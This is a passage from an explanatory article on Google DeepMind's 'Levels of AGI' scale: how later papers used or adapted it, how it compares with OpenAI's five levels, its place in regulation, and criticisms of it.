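
- comparing models with one another
- assessing risks and finding ways to reduce them
- giving policymakers and regulators clear criteria
- identifying goals, predictions and risks for research and development
- understanding and communicating how far along the path to AGI the field has come

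Some of these purposes, such as stating a research goal by naming a level, require little more than agreed terms. Comparing two models also requires test results, and "Levels of AGI" introduced the scale without a benchmark to produce them.

### How Google DeepMind has used the levels

In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They set its scope at Exceptional AGI, the later name for Level 4 (the 99th percentile). The scale is useful here because safety methods that work on a system as good as the median programmer may fail on one that outperforms nearly all programmers, and readers can see from the level which kind of system the paper addresses.

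In its public announcement, Google (2025) used a lower threshold, defining AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" without giving a percentile or saying which humans it meant. That definition is closest to Competent AGI on the 2023 grid, two levels below the systems Shah and colleagues were writing about. Google also suggested that AGI could arrive "within the coming years", which is a much bolder forecast if AGI means Exceptional AGI than if it means Competent AGI.

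*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), uses the scale's name "Competent AGI" but not most of the others. It equates the term with its own definition of AGI, a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Legg and Dafoe are among the report's 14 authors, who first published it in June 2026 and later revised it.

The match is only approximate. The 2023 threshold for Competent is the median *skilled* adult, whereas Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the median performance of today's humans. The difference is large for specialised skills. Most people can't translate Finnish at all, so a poor translation program could beat the median human while falling far short of the median person who knows Finnish.

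Genewein and colleagues changed the meaning of superintelligence more. The 2023 definition required a general system to outperform every individual human at a wide range of tasks. Theirs requires it to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything people do. For example, a superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

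The 2010 date addresses which tools the humans in a comparison may use, a question Morris and colleagues had left open. People become more capable as their technology improves, so the standard for machines keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. Fixing the date, the size of the group and the time allowed rules that out.

Genewein and colleagues say that detailed distinctions between levels are beyond the scope of their report. They treat intelligence as a continuum, drawing on a score that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The score averages an agent's performance across all computable tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones. Nobody can calculate it exactly, and Genewein and colleagues do not apply it literally. They use it to argue that they need a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence but no precise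 boundary for either.

A continuum fits the 2023 principle that a definition should describe a path rather than a single endpoint, but without names for the intermediate stages, it is harder to say where a system is on that path. Genewein and colleagues write that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be "a form of artificial superintelligence". The 2023 grid would class the same system as Expert AGI, two levels below superintelligence.

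*What comes after AGI?*, Genewein's November 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, presented the subject to a wider audience. It begins with "the continuum of general intelligence" and covers four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves AI.

### From levels to cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's most direct attempt to make the levels measurable was *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026. In it, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) called "Levels of AGI" a first step and wrote that "there is no clear framework for measuring progress" toward AGI. The 13 authors include Morris, Dafoe and Legg, three of the eight people who proposed the levels.

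Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, or producing outputs such as text, speech and movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which here means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and switching between approaches

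The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Like the 2023 principles, the list covers what a system can do, not how it does it.

They then propose a procedure for comparing an AI system with people:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. They keep the tasks private so that the system cannot have learned the answers in training, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results.
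2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and the same access to tools.
3. For each faculty, testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperformed. The ten results together form its cognitive profile.

A profile shows weaknesses that an overall rating can hide. The 2023 rating depends on performance across most tasks, so a Competent system could still be poor at some, such as spatial reasoning. Burnell and colleagues score each faculty separately, and they expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some things most people can do. They discuss two strong profiles, one above the human median and one at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. These percentiles match those of Competent and Exceptional AGI, but Burnell and colleagues don't use those names for the profiles.

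The percentiles also refer to different people. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the levels compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. A broad sample makes sense for memory or attention, which everyone uses, but it would be a poor standard for programming, because most adults can't program. A result at the 50th percentile of a cognitive profile is therefore not equivalent to a Competent rating.

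Burnell and colleagues propose to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because users rarely have access to the model alone. They accept that this can make the same model look more intelligent when a developer builds better software around it. The 2023 paper listed creativity among the things a benchmark should measure. Burnell and colleagues would instead measure abilities that contribute to creativity, such as producing many distinct ideas, because judgements of creative quality are so subjective.

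Burnell and colleagues' procedure still needs tests. They found large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them. In the 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues considered metacognition and learning new skills essential to generality, so the gaps affect the part of the scale that most needed measuring.

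### Ratings of actual models

The later Google DeepMind papers do not include the skill-by-skill ratings that Morris and colleagues wanted in each model's documentation. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for three hypothetical systems.

Genewein and colleagues write that current models are "already superhuman in many respects" but not yet general enough to be AGI. That puts the models below Competent AGI, so on the 2023 grid they can only be Emerging AGI, the same cell as ChatGPT and Bard in September 2023.

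Yet the systems have changed enormously. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The chatbots of 2023 were rated Competent at "simple coding". If both generations belong in the same cell, the overall rating is nearly useless for reporting progress. Ratings for separate skills would show the change, which is a good reason to publish them.

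### Other researchers' versions

Some researchers outside Google DeepMind have used the grid to set goals, one of its five purposes. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table of levels and marks a path on it from Emerging to Expert AGI, through systems that excel in particular fields while keeping their general abilities. The paper also classes the two lowest levels of broad AI as an "Intermediate State" that struggles to produce high value, a judgement not in the original grid.

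*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) draws on the six principles of Morris and colleagues but defines its own three levels. At Level 1, "Embryonic AGI" matches or beats people on specific benchmark tasks. At Level 2, a system can replace people in many tasks but still needs them to develop it. At Level 3, "Ultimate AGI" can develop itself from a vague goal without human help. This scale mainly tracks how much AI still depends on its human developers, which Morris and colleagues do not measure. "Level 3" can therefore mean matching the top tenth of skilled adults or improving itself unaided, depending on the paper.

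The grid was still in use in September 2026, when *Defining AI Agents* included an adapted version in a survey of ways to define and test AI agents. The survey also reports a 2025 objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the grid treats generality as either narrow or general. They proposed five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, so the grid has a critic inside the company as well.

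Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are right about the table. It has only two columns for generality, so it cannot distinguish a system that handles most office work from one that can also teach, negotiate and do research. In the text, however, Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower. Finer levels of generality in the table would help, but somebody would still have to choose the tasks.

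### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown employees a five-level scale for tracking its progress toward AGI. Its numbered levels resemble those in "Levels of AGI" but measure something else.

| Level | "Levels of AGI", general systems | OpenAI's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Chatbots: AI that can hold a conversation |
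| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Reasoners: human-level problem solving |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Agents: systems that can take actions |
| 4 | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Innovators: AI that can aid invention |
| 5 | Superintelligence: better than all humans | Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization |

Morris and colleagues measure how well a system performs across many tasks, and rate autonomy on a separate scale. OpenAI's levels describe kinds of work, and moving up them involves both more ability and more independence. Describing kinds of work makes the levels easier to explain to employees or investors, since most people can picture an agent more readily than a 90th percentile, but it also makes them less exact. For example, the short description of Level 3 refers to agents that take actions, but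 does not specify how often they must succeed.

OpenAI reportedly placed itself at Level 1 of its own scale in 2024, close to Level 2, which happened to match the Emerging rating that Morris and colleagues had given ChatGPT. The two scales now give different ratings. An AI system that can construct a new mathematical proof seems to qualify as an Innovator, Level 4 on OpenAI's scale, but Genewein and colleagues judge that today's models have not reached Level 2 on the scale from "Levels of AGI". Both ratings can be correct, because a system can make discoveries in mathematics and still fail at many ordinary tasks.

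### Risk and regulation

Nine days after the preprint appeared, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed it in his newsletter, Import AI (2023). Clark hoped that the next time people tried to define AGI in policy, "we can just point people to this" and move on to what to do about AGI. He liked that the scale used human performance as its baseline, because human performance is measurable.

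The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead uses training computation, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Computation is a crude guide to ability, but a company can count it without agreeing on a set of tasks or testing a sample of skilled adults. In 2026 Burnell and colleagues still thought the lack of good measurements made it difficult for policymakers "to craft effective governance".

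Google DeepMind uses a separate scheme for dangerous abilities. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Keeping the schemes separate is sensible because a system can be dangerous in one field while its general rating stays low. The levels of AGI have been more useful for stating what kind of future system a safety plan covers, as Shah and colleagues did, than for deciding which precautions a current system needs.

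### Objections and the case for the levels

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, welcomed the paper in MIT Technology Review in November 2023. He thought it brought much-needed clarity, since too many people used the term AGI without thinking much about what they meant. The levels can provide this clarity even without a benchmark, because having to choose between Competent and Exceptional AGI makes a person's forecast clearer.

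In an article in *Science* a few months before the preprint, Melanie Mitchell argued that a machine's success on a test made for people may not mean what a person's success means. The machine's training data may have included the questions or very similar ones. The machine may also rely on superficial patterns and fail when someone rewords the problem. A person who passes a law exam can usually apply the same understanding elsewhere, but testers can't assume that about a language model. This problem affects the levels because every rating from Competent upwards compares machines with people.

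Burnell and colleagues answer much of this with private tasks, which make memorised answers less likely, and varied formats, which make it harder to succeed with one trick. They also warn that a test may fail to isolate the ability it is supposed to measure. These precautions can't guarantee that a system with a high score will do well at real work, so they say anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual job.

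Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) raise another criticism in *Unsocial Intelligence*, about who decides what counts as AGI. They argue that definitions of AGI contain contested social and political values even when their authors present them as technical. They describe "Levels of AGI" as a "purportedly deflationary" account, one that starts from apparently neutral aims such as a common language and standards for measurement. They want choices about future AI to be more democratic and to involve more of the people affected.

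The criticism is strongest where the scale is least complete. If one benchmark consisted mainly of programming, mathematics and report writing, and another gave equal weight to teaching children, settling disputes and comforting the sick, the same system could be Competent on the first and Emerging on the second, even if both tests were accurate. Better statistics can't determine which benchmark to use, because the choice depends on which human abilities matter most.

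Morris defended the scheme as practical and empirical, which is true of the percentiles, because once people agree on a task and a comparison group, testers can find out whether a system outperforms half of that group. But disagreement about which tasks to choose, which Morris described as still a research question, is partly about values. Morris and colleagues allowed for some of these differences in 2023 by counting social and artistic value alongside economic value. They also proposed that a benchmark include a procedure for agreeing on new tasks, but did not say who would take part or what would happen if they disagreed.
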